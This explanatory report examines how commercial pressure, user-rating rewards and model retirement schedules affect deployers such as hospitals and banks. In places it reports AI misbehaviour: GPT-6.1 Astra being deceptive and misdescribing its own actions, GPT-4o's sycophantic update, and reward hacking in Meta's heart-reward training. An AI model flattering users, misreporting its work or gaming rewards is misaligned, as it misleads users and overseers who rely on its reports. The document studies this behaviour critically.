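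Business customers may have given OpenAI a reason to launch soon. According to Fortune (2026), the company sees sales of cyberdefense models as a critical source of revenue, although at first only a small group of testers got Astra's strongest cyber features. In its statements, OpenAI doesn't mention any hospital, bank or other customer asking for a later date or more testing.

Competition for consumers could explain why the release came only two days after the critical rating, but there is no direct evidence for this. Mills (2026) writes in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares at valuations in the trillions and needed ever better models to justify them. This gave both companies a motive to move quickly, but it doesn't show how they chose any particular date.

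### Why OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*, reports that in testing the model was more deceptive than the previous version and sometimes described its actions inaccurately. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was less lazy but wasn't good enough at staying within its authorised task or telling users about its work.

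These are general safety failures, so the decision benefited every deployer. In the constructed example, the developer puts consumer revenue first, but here OpenAI gave up a launch in its two fastest markets.

The loss may have been small, because GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for only 25 days when the cancellation became public. Programmers and chat users would also have noticed some of the faults. A programmer who lets a model edit a large program needs to know what it changed, just as a doctor needs to know where the information in a note came from. When a safety problem also makes the product worse, even fast-moving customers give the developer a reason to wait. Those customers would give the developer less reason to fix a fault that appeared only in hospital records.

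Public scrutiny was also unusually strong. On 12 September the four largest AI companies had endorsed slower development and put safety ahead of growth, "even at a cost", as Berkowitz (2026) put it in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Launching a more deceptive model a few weeks later would have been embarrassing. Jain's explanation mentions neither public scrutiny nor business customers, and no published evidence shows that either changed the decision.

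### Anthropic's delay and the role of staff

Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was trying to hold itself to a higher standard, not responding to a security incident (Ortutay, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). The company also paused the general release of new frontier models (the most capable ones), according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026). It moved staff to security work, and they found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

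This delay probably set the company back less than a six-week halt to all research would have. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates that it will postpone dangerous AI capabilities by only two or three days, or perhaps slightly longer, because the company's other research continues.

Employees can also push a company towards caution. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, recalls asking recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which safety practice had attracted them to Anthropic. After a few did, the other companies usually became much more interested in that practice. On this account, safety can matter commercially even when customers don't pay for it. Amodei also says Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier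 Essay*, thinks the company sometimes accepts short-term losses to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't.

### What a common waiting period would change

Amodei's November essay proposes a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside companies. The law would also impose a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a developer could not use a much more capable new model to improve its future models. A government agency could lengthen the period.

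Because the waiting period would limit only research, a developer could still sell access to the new model through a chat app on the first day. The rule would therefore not itself give hospitals a better-tested model at launch. Mandatory testing could affect launch dates directly, as could the power Amodei would give the government to block unsafe releases.

The wait could still make new versions less frequent. In 2026 Anthropic launched a new Opus about every 60 days on average. If each one had been enough of an advance to trigger the rule, the next would often have been ready before the company could use the previous one for research. Less frequent versions might give hospitals and banks more time to complete their own checks, but the company could continue its research with an older model.

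That is one reason the estimated effects are modest. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group Lifland writes for, so the two sets of estimates are not independent. ASI (artificial superintelligence) is AI far more capable than people.

| Length of wait | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all office work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
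|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days for a 60-day wait |

Amodei (2026) argued in an earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. By these estimates, the proposed waiting period would provide only part of that time.

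Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment and may lengthen it. A Straits Times report links the choice of 14 days, rather than the proposed 60 to 90, to pressure from investors. Anthropic's shares fell below their initial price in the week before the announcement and rose by about 8% in early trading on the day, which neither confirms nor rules out that explanation. However, without a common rule, a longer wait would have given Anthropic's rivals an advantage. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the company's offer to a driver slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

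### Who would pay for the wait

David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his argument that the plan creates fixed costs, which a large developer with one family of models can absorb. A firm that builds many small custom models would have to pay them repeatedly.

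This objection applies more to assessments and evaluators than to the waiting period. A company that adapts an existing model for hospitals isn't building one with much greater capabilities, so it shouldn't have to wait. Companies at the frontier would have to wait, and the leader might lose the most. It could not use its best model for research for up to 90 days, while a rival whose new model only caught up might be free to use its own. If the rule also applied to the rival, the leader would find it easier to stay ahead. So whether the waiting period favours Anthropic depends on how a law defines "significantly greater capabilities".

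Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting the industry police itself. Karpf points out that Anthropic was leading the race when Amodei called for a slower one. Sacks, by contrast, told Anthropic and OpenAI in September to slow down without asking for anything in return and to leave discipline to product liability, as *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports. The cancelled GPT-6.1 launch shows that a company can hold back a model without a new law. But the developer had just released another model, so the case is little guide to whether a company that was falling behind would do the same.

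Amodei argues that coordination would let companies do safety work without losing their commercial advantage. In the constructed example, coordination would remove the 90 that a rival gains. But companies that agree among themselves to delay products may break competition law, and Amodei accepts that some forms of coordination would need government support. The rule would also have to cover the relevant rivals, because, as Mills notes, customers can switch to suppliers of open-weight models, some of them outside the United States. If enough customers switched during a common delay, the delaying companies would still lose much of the 90.

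OpenAI proposes a limit that depends on evidence instead of a fixed number of days. Companies would have to prove that their safeguards work before building models beyond the next level of capability, according to VandeHei and Allen. A developer that finished its safety work sooner could move ahead sooner, so the limit would reward good safety work, which a fixed waiting period can't do. But someone would have to judge the evidence, and Lifland expects disputes because the science of measuring these risks is still immature. A fixed waiting period avoids much of this dispute because the delay is the same whatever the tests find. By early December, Congress had passed neither kind of limit.

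## How consumer feedback changes a shared model

Chat users can influence both how a model behaves and when it is released. Developers collect users' ratings and can train the model to get higher ones. Businesses that build on the same model may then get behaviour that chat users preferred, depending on which version they use.

### From ratings to a launch

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates the models in ChatGPT. Post-training begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from examples of ideal answers. In the reinforcement learning that follows, the model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Some signals measure whether an answer is correct or safe, and others measure whether users like it.

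Users rate only a small share of answers, so a developer can train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers users would like, and use its predictions as the score.

The result depends on how much weight each signal gets. Suppose a user shows the model a weak business plan. A frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on predicted user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal has 90% of the weight, the frank answer has the higher total, 0.76 to 0.63. If the main signal's weight falls to 60%, the flattering answer has the higher total, 0.72 to 0.64. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI doesn't publish its own, but a model can become a flatterer this way without anyone choosing that as a goal.

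After a new version passes OpenAI's own tests, the company gives it to a small number of users in a live trial, or A/B test. It compares their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between pairs of answers and how much they use the app. User approval can therefore affect both training and the decision to launch. A model trained to please users will tend to do well in a trial that measures user approval, so the trial is a poor check on the effects of that training.

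### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's April update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, changed several things at once, including how the model used memories of earlier conversations and how recent its data was. It also added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The company called this an early assessment and hasn't published a test that separates the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

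OpenAI's automated tests gave good results, and users in the live trial seemed to like the new version. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. None of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. OpenAI used its tests for deception and made-up answers mainly to track progress.

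OpenAI launched the update despite the testers' unease because the results were good and the trial users approved. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, considers this the company's biggest mistake. Speed may also have played a part. An OpenAI employee who worked on the model's design said the company had never shipped an update to the main GPT-4o line faster (Neowin, *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality*, 2025).

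OpenAI began rolling out the GPT‑4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode.

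OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future launches and to treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when live trials looked good. It also said it would release some updates to volunteers first and give more weight to long-term satisfaction than to immediate ratings. In 2026 it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because the model was deceptive and reported its own work poorly, which is the kind of decision it had promised to make.

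Steven Adler, who used to lead OpenAI's tests for dangerous capabilities, agreed that the company should have tested for sycophancy. But in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (2025), he asked what such tests would have shown. A test helps only if the company acts on a bad result even when users like the model.

### Which business customers got the update

Deployers could access GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface (API) under more than one name, and the name they used determined whether a change in ChatGPT also changed their products.

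| Where the request went | Version behind it in spring 2025 | April update |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | The current chat version | Yes |
| `chatgpt-4o-latest` in the API | Normally the current chat version | Unclear |
| `gpt-4o` in the API | A fixed snapshot from August 2024 | No |

The versions in the second and third rows come from a reply on OpenAI's developer forum, *Why Does OpenAI's API Struggle to Match ChatGPT's Commercial Response Quality*. The entry "unclear" is there because news reports conflict. Neowin reported on 25 April that developers couldn't yet get the update through the API, but The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* says `chatgpt-4o-latest` still pointed to the newest ChatGPT model. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* don't resolve the conflict. The March entry says that month's update also went to `chatgpt-4o-latest`, but the April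 entry doesn't mention the API.

OpenAI has not published how many customers used each version, but a hospital supplier or a bank had good reasons to use the fixed one. OpenAI recommended it for most products and suggested the moving version for trying out the latest chat improvements. The moving version cost twice as much for input and 50% more for output, and Willison (2025) warned that it was risky to build on because it could change without notice. The forum reply describes plain `gpt-4o` as the version that supports function calling, which lets a model use other software. A bank's agent needs function calling to look up an account.

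In the April update, consumer feedback mainly changed the consumer product. The update probably reached some businesses through the moving version, if that did change, and through staff who used ChatGPT at work. It would not have affected deployers on the fixed snapshot. The case shows that ratings can make a model less safe, but it isn't good evidence that they made hospital or banking products less safe.

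Consumer preferences can still reach the fixed versions later. When OpenAI announced the March 2025 improvements, it planned to include them in a dated API model within weeks. If OpenAI had taken longer to notice the sycophancy, the April changes might have ended up in a dated model too. In February and May 2026, it updated the style of GPT-5.2 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant in both ChatGPT and the API. A business that chose one of these models for its low cost or speed could get a style developed largely for conversation.

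Other changes affect only the chat app because they don't alter the model's weights. In January 2026, OpenAI made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational by changing ChatGPT's system prompt, which deployers replace with their own. That month it also reduced the thinking time of one of its models in ChatGPT because users preferred faster replies.

OpenAI still offers both kinds of version. OpenAI's *Chat Latest* describes a moving version that follows ChatGPT and recommends a different model for production, meaning finished products that customers rely on. In October 2026 OpenAI updated the moving version again and recommended the GPT-6 family for production. Offering both gives careful deployers some protection from sudden changes, but each new production model can still contain what the developer learned from chat users.

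### What happens when a model trains on user ratings

Meta tested this directly in its own chat app. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which answers users would give a heart, called a Love reaction. Only about one answer in a thousand got one. They then trained three versions of a Llama model that differed only in the weight placed on predicted hearts, and showed each version at least a million prompts from real users.

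| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts from users | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The "bye" column shows reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing what its trainers wanted. Users often gave a heart to a friendly goodbye, so the version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly mid-conversation. Hearts became more common mostly in role play, relationship support and casual chat.

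The effect on refusals matters more for other deployers. Users seldom give a heart to an answer that refuses their request, even when the refusal is right, so the reward model sometimes penalised valid refusals. Han and colleagues tried to filter these cases out of the training data, with little success, and relied on a separate safety signal to compensate. Safety scores still fell in both versions trained on hearts. Refusals are part of the general safety that every deployer inherits, so a chat app's ratings could plausibly weaken a hospital's or bank's product, though Han and colleagues tested only the chat app.

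Developers also have a commercial reason to use such ratings. In Meta's data, users whose share of hearts on the first day was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. This correlation may simply reflect that people who already liked the app gave more hearts.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why people reward agreement. It reports three experiments with 2,405 volunteers in the United States. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict in their lives with either a sycophantic model or one that challenged them. Those who talked to the sycophantic model came away about 25% more convinced that they were right and about 10% less willing to repair the relationship.

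Across the experiments, people rated the sycophantic answers 9 to 15% higher in quality. In the two experiments with a reported figure, they were also 13% more likely to say they would return to the model. If ratings like these are used as a training reward, training will favour the answers that left people with worse judgment. But the participants only stated an intention to return, after a single exchange, and no version of the model took a neutral position.

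Training a model to sound friendlier may also make it less accurate. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, trained five models to sound warmer and compared each with its original. The warm versions' error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher on the tasks tested. Meta's training on hearts also made the model's tone more positive, so a developer that wants only a more pleasant style may also get more errors.

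### How much of the sycophancy comes from ratings

Models can be sycophantic even before preference training, in which they learn from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three sycophancy tests on three small open models at each stage of training, which gave nine comparisons. After supervised fine-tuning, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they showed after preference training. Preference training increased sycophancy in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

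This weakens the common view that user preferences are the main cause, and puts more responsibility on the developers who choose the earlier training data. It doesn't contradict OpenAI's explanation, because a model can already be sycophantic and become more so when live ratings are given more weight. None of the three models went through a feedback loop like ChatGPT's.

The tests are also imperfect. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) examines SycEval, one of the three tests that Yang and colleagues used. SycEval challenges a model with a series of objections that vary in timing and strength at once, so it's hard to tell which changed the model's answer. The paper also cites earlier findings that phrasing a user's message as a question instead of an assertion substantially changes the measured sycophancy.

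Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, measure something narrower, namely how far a model's support for a factual claim follows the user's apparent belief. Their test covers 18 models and 349 claims, with more than 11,000 prompts that express different degrees of belief. Other AI models estimate the probability that each prompt and each answer implies. For each claim, the researchers fit this line:

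logit(c) = α + β · logit(v)

Here v is the probability the user seems to give the claim, and c is the probability the model's answer expresses. The logit of a probability p is log(p/(1 − p)). The score is the average β multiplied by 100, so a score of zero means that the user's belief makes no difference to the answer. If a user's apparent belief rises from 50% to 90%, the probability expressed by a model with a score of 20 rises from 50% to about 61%.

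| Model (August 2026) | Score in conversation | Score when given a task |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | 28 | 70 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash (Google) | 16 | 65 |
| Grok 4.6 (xAI) | 14 | 34 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 7 | 18 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 (Meta) | 5 | 17 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 1 | 19 |

All 18 models did worse when the user gave them a task. Accuracy clearly mattered in these tasks, which included a request for a health sign that contained an exaggerated figure. Business products mostly involve tasks, so a model that corrects people in a chat app may still copy a false assumption into a bank's report or a patient's record.

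The ranking doesn't clearly separate developers that depend on consumers from those that depend on businesses. Anthropic, which earns most of its revenue from businesses, has the lowest score in conversation, but Meta's model, which serves a huge number of consumers, has the second lowest and does slightly better on tasks. The scores also depend on the AI judge. Every model's task score was 6 to 34 points higher with one judge than with the other, although the order hardly changed. The test used single exchanges in English and predates the models that OpenAI and Anthropic released in November.

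### Users who wanted to keep GPT-4o

Consumers can also press a developer to keep a model. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many paying users protested, and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying users. Yang and colleagues mention a backlash from users who had come to depend on GPT-4o, and lawsuits that link sycophancy to delusions and deaths.

The version these users defended was not the one from April, and they may have valued its style, its familiarity or its fit with their work rather than flattery. Still, their protests gave OpenAI a commercial reason to keep a model that its own staff had worried was sycophantic.

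OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after protests had delayed the retirement. It made no change to the API at the time, so businesses could keep using the model after chat users had lost it.

### Faults that only users find

Consumer feedback can reveal faults that testing misses, because no set of tests covers everything people do with a model. Suppose a fault appears once in a million conversations. If 500 million people each have one conversation a week, about 500 will encounter it every week. A hospital group that produces 10,000 notes a week would see it about once every two years, and might not recognise it as a fault of the model.

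OpenAI noticed the April problem within two days of the full rollout, after its own tests and the small trial had missed it. In June 2025 it withdrew a new snapshot of another model, o4-mini, less than a week after release, because automated monitoring found more content that broke OpenAI's rules. A deployer that waits a few weeks before adopting a new version can benefit from such discoveries without exposing its own customers to the problems.

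Consumer conversations can also help a developer fix a fault without using approval as the reward. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) studied a million conversations in its chat app, of which about 38,000 asked for personal guidance. An automated classifier found sycophancy in 9% of the guidance conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The rate was 18% when users pushed back, twice as high as when they didn't.

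Anthropic used these patterns to write artificial conversations about relationships. Claude produced two answers to each, and another copy of Claude graded them against the company's written principles. The company then tested the new models on real conversations that users had shared through the feedback button, in which earlier versions had been sycophantic. Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationships, and it also improved in the other areas of guidance.

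Here Anthropic used users' behaviour to choose what to examine, and its written principles to decide which answers to reward in training. This avoids the main weakness of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but it relies on Claude to grade Claude's answers. Anthropic says it can't tell how much of the improvement came from the new data, because many other things changed between the two versions.

Business customers can benefit too, since Anthropic also sells them Opus 4.7. They would gain most where their problem resembles one chat users have, such as a model that gives way when someone objects. Chat users are much less likely to reveal that a model misreads a hospital's drug list or misapplies a bank's credit rules. A deployer that stays on Opus 4.6 avoids unwanted changes in later versions but doesn't get the repair until it approves a newer one.

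## What happens to slow-moving users when a model is replaced

A deployer can stay on Claude Opus 4.6 only until Anthropic retires it. Anthropic promises to keep that version available until at least 5 February 2027, a year after its launch. Requests to a retired model fail, so any product built on it has to switch to another model or stop.

For a slow-moving deployer, that can mean repeating an approval that took most of a year.

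### Fixed versions and names that move

A snapshot usually has a date or version number in its name, such as `gpt-4o-2024-08-06`. Providers redirect other names, such as OpenAI's `chatgpt-4o-latest`, to newer versions. According to Google's changelog, `gemini-flash-latest` on its developer service pointed to a preview of Gemini 3 Flash starting in January 2026 and to Gemini 3.5 Flash starting in May. A deployer using that name got the new model without doing anything.

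A provider can also redirect a numbered model name to a different version. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026, and on 8 October it began sending all requests for that model to Gemini 3.8 Flash. A deployer that had chosen the fixed version could use it for at most 56 days.

Rerouting requests from a retired model to another one keeps a chat app running, but in a hospital an error message may be safer. The supplier learns at once from failed requests that its approved model is gone, and doctors can write their notes by hand for a day. If the requests are rerouted, the tool keeps working, and people may not notice that it now runs on a model the supplier never tested. Microsoft, which sells other developers' models through its cloud, lets customers of its standard service choose whether to upgrade as soon as there is a new default version, upgrade only when their current version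 is retired, or never upgrade and let the product stop working.

### How long each seller keeps a model

The table compares the terms that OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft publish for finished models with Google's terms and record on the two services through which it sells models. On the service for large organisations, Google Cloud announces a model's retirement date once the next stable version is out. For the developer service, the table shows what Google did in 2026.

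| Seller | How long a model stays | Notice | What happens afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No minimum beyond the notice period | 6 months, or 3 for specialised variants | Requests fail |
| Anthropic | At least a year for current models | At least 60 days | Requests fail |
| Google, developer service | 56 days in the shortest case | From none to 103 days | Requests fail or go to another model |
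| Google Cloud | At least a year for most current models with a date, about six months for two | Starts after the next stable version | Requests fail |
| Microsoft | 18 months, or 12 for some suppliers' models | Date set at launch, reminder at least 60 days before | Upgrade or failure |

Developers can retire preview models, which they release for early trials, much sooner. OpenAI may give two weeks' notice before retiring them and advises against using them in critical products.

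The promises also have exceptions. OpenAI can give less notice when safety or compliance requires it, and Microsoft can retire a model early because of a security problem. In October 2026 OpenAI gave users of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 three months' notice, although its terms promise six for generally available models. That notice covers the August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o, a frozen version that the sycophantic April 2025 update did not change.

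Sellers can also retire the same model on different dates. Microsoft retired that GPT-4o snapshot on its standard service in March 2026, more than nine months before OpenAI's retirement date. Snowflake's *Cortex model deprecations for May 2026* listed Claude Opus 4 for removal on 1 May, 45 days before Anthropic retired it. Amazon Web Services usually sets its own dates, but its *Model lifecycle* lists GPT-6.1 Sol as an exception that follows OpenAI's terms. A hospital supplier therefore needs to check its seller's schedule as well as the developer's.

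Anthropic says it retires models to free capacity for new ones. Google gave a similar reason in September 2026 when it closed its Gemini 2.5 models to new users. Old snapshots take up computing power that could run newer models, which bring in most of Anthropic's revenue. A bank that wants to keep a two-year-old model therefore has little commercial leverage unless it pays for its own capacity. OpenAI sometimes lets customers do this after a shutdown.

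### How much approved use is left

The time a deployer can use an approved model is:

usable life = guaranteed availability − validation time

If the seller guarantees a model snapshot for twelve months, a tool that takes nine months to validate has three months of approved use left, while one that takes three months has nine.

Sellers often keep models available for longer than they guarantee. The next table uses actual retirement dates, including those already announced for 2027, and measures time from the model's launch or the date in its name. It assumes the deployer starts validation on the first day. The date for Google Cloud comes from its guide to changing models.

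| Model and seller | Days available | Left after a 90-day validation | Left after a 270-day validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 snapshot (OpenAI) | 891 | 801 | 621 |
| Same snapshot (Microsoft, standard service) | 602 | 512 | 332 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 491 | 401 | 221 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 424 | 334 | 154 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash (Google Cloud) | 168 | 78 | None |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash (Google, developer service) | 56 | None | None |

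A user who must approve a model before using it also needs time to approve its replacement. Suppose a hospital supplier began validating Opus 4.5 at its launch on 24 November 2025 and took 270 days. It could start using the model in late August 2026. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic gave notice that it would retire the model on 22 January 2027. If the supplier waited for that notice before validating the recommended replacement, Opus 5.5, and again took 270 days, it would finish in August 2027 and have no approved model for about seven months.

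To avoid the gap, the user would have had to start approving a successor by late April 2026, four months before it finished approving Opus 4.5. The newest candidate then was Opus 4.7, which had been on sale for less than two weeks.

A deployer with a nine-month validation and a twelve-month guarantee needs a newly approved version every three months. Each approval takes nine months, so the deployer must run three validations at once. Few hospital suppliers could afford that, so the realistic choices are a shorter validation, a longer guarantee or a period without an approved model.

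Microsoft's 18 months look generous by comparison, but it names the official replacement only 90 to 120 days before retirement. Microsoft argues that if it chose earlier, the model might no longer be the best by the time customers move. This makes sense for customers who can switch in a few weeks, but a deployer whose validation takes nine months has to guess the replacement or choose its own. On Microsoft's clouds for US government bodies, the old and new versions usually overlap for 30 days, so some of the customers with the strictest approvals get the least time to compare the two.

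Fine-tuning makes it harder to switch to a new model. Google Cloud's customers can't transfer a fine-tuned model to a newer Gemini and must run the tuning again. OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned versions together with their base model, and from 6 January 2027 even existing customers won't be able to start new tuning jobs through its self-serve platform. A deployer that had used the platform to teach an OpenAI model its clinical vocabulary would then need another method for the successor.

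### What changes between versions

The more differently the new version behaves, the less of the old validation still holds. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) was the first well-known attempt to measure such differences. It compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on the same tasks. On 50 programming problems, the share of GPT-4's answers that ran and passed as submitted fell from 52% to 10%.

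The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that this did not show GPT-4 had become worse at programming. The June model put formatting marks around its code, and the test counted such answers as failures. When Chen and colleagues removed the marks in a later version of the paper, the June model solved 70% of the problems, against 52% for the March model. GPT-4 had become better at programming and worse at following the instruction to return only code. The formatting would still have broken a deployer's product if its software ran the answers directly.

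The same study tested GPT-4 on questions from the US medical licensing exam. Accuracy fell from about 87% to 82%, but the two versions gave different answers to about 12% of the questions. The new version corrected some mistakes and made new ones, so a hospital that compared only the two totals would have missed most of the change.

Replacing a model can also matter when accuracy does not fall. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, asked models from several years 500 health questions. About 26% of answers from the 2022 models included a medical disclaimer, and about 1% from the 2025 models did. The comparison mixes models from different developers, and a disclaimer may add little to a good answer. But a deployer that relied on the model's own warnings would have lost them through upgrades alone.

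Banks may also struggle to tell what an upgrade changed, because a model's answers can vary even when nobody replaces it. In *LLM Output Drift* (2025), Khatchadourian and Franco repeated regulated financial tasks on five models with the randomness setting at zero. Two small models gave identical answers every time, while the largest did so in 12.5% of cases. A bank therefore has to run each test several times on both versions before it can attribute a difference to the upgrade.

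Developers' own instructions describe changes that a general benchmark would barely detect. Google Cloud's guide warns that Gemini 3 Pro and later models no longer apply text recognition to scanned PDFs by default, which could matter to a clinic that receives referral letters by fax. The default amount of reasoning fell from high to medium between Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The guide also includes instructions that deployers can add if 3.5 Flash becomes sycophantic. It recommends repeating every evaluation from the original launch and, in healthcare and finance, seeking risk and compliance approval early.

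In a post on Google's developer forum, *Regarding the deprecation schedule for gemini-3.1-flash-lite-preview on the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, a customer who used the model as a strict criterion for decisions feared that even small shifts in its answers would endanger the whole system. The customer was partly responsible for the problem, having built a live product on a preview model.

### How regulators handle a change of model

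A US medical device manufacturer normally needs to make a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since 2022, the law has also allowed manufacturers to submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes they expect to make, the tests each one must pass and the risks involved. If the FDA authorises the plan with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes later without another review. The FDA published its final guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024.

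A plan removes the wait for agency review but not the testing. If validation takes nine months, with six for testing and three for review, a plan shortens it to six. If the replacement model's snapshot is guaranteed for twelve months, that leaves six months of approved use instead of three.

Such plans suit a manufacturer that retrains its own model, because it knows what it intends to change. They work less well when a supplier changes the model. The manufacturer could list "move to the supplier's next version" and set the tests, but it can't describe in advance how the next Opus will differ from the current one. The vaguer the description, the less the FDA can judge before authorising the plan. Plans work even less well when the supplier reroutes requests to a new model, because that model would be running before the manufacturer had carried out any of the planned tests.

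Since February 2026, the FDA's quality rules have incorporated ISO 13485, an international standard for device makers. Where it applies, the standard calls for a written agreement that a supplier will give notice before changing a product in a way that affects the purchaser's requirements. Google announced the rerouting of Gemini 3.7 Flash in its list of changes on the day the change took effect. A manufacturer that needs more warning has to negotiate it or buy through a service that offers it.

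US banking rules have become less detailed. Under the 2011 guidance, a bank was supposed to validate its own use of a model it had bought and plan for the seller ending support. In April 2026, the federal bank supervisors replaced that guidance with a version that excludes generative AI. A bank must still manage the risks of its AI customer service agent and its suppliers under general rules, including 2023 guidance on third parties. But no model-risk guidance now specifies how much of the validation the bank should repeat when the supplier changes the model.

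In Canada, by contrast, the federal supervisor's new guideline on models explicitly covers AI, including models from outside suppliers. The Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions published the final version, Guideline E-23, in September 2025, and it takes effect on 1 May 2027. Under the guideline, banks and insurers are expected to monitor models and review significant changes in proportion to the risk. So a Canadian bank will remain responsible for checking a change it did not choose and may not have been able to postpone.

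Bank supervisors in both countries regulate the bank, and the FDA regulates the medical device manufacturer. None of these rules requires the developer of a general-purpose model to keep an old version running until its deployers have finished their checks.

### When access ends early

The clearest withdrawal of 2026 was Anthropic's 19-day suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June. Anthropic promises 60 days' notice before it retires a model, but this did not protect deployers because the suspension was temporary. Fable 5 is now back on the normal schedule and will not be retired before 9 June 2027. A deployer with a second approved model could switch to it during the suspension. Slow adoption would have protected a hospital with a long validation cycle, because Fable 5 had only just come out and the hospital would not yet have been using it for patients.

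Google's withdrawals in the autumn were permanent. It released Gemini 4 Argon on 13 October, describing it as its most capable model for complex work. On 1 December it announced that it would send Argon's requests to Gemini 4 Carbon from 15 December, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which republishes Google's notices. That gives Argon 63 days on the developer service. The two models accept the same requests at the same price, so most products should keep working. But Carbon can spend longer thinking, and Google advised customers to check their time limits and settings before the switch.

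Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash had been available for much longer, but their users also got little warning. On 18 September, Google told them that the models were not deprecated and would stay available until further notice. It deprecated both 45 days later and began rerouting requests on 1 December.

Customers of Google Cloud have more time, because Argon will stay there until at least 13 October 2027. Google has also postponed the retirement of Gemini 2.5 Flash Image on that service from October 2026 to March 2027, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. So a regulated deployer can avoid much of the disruption by choosing its seller carefully. The later dates are less help to a small health start-up that built on the developer service because it was easier to join.

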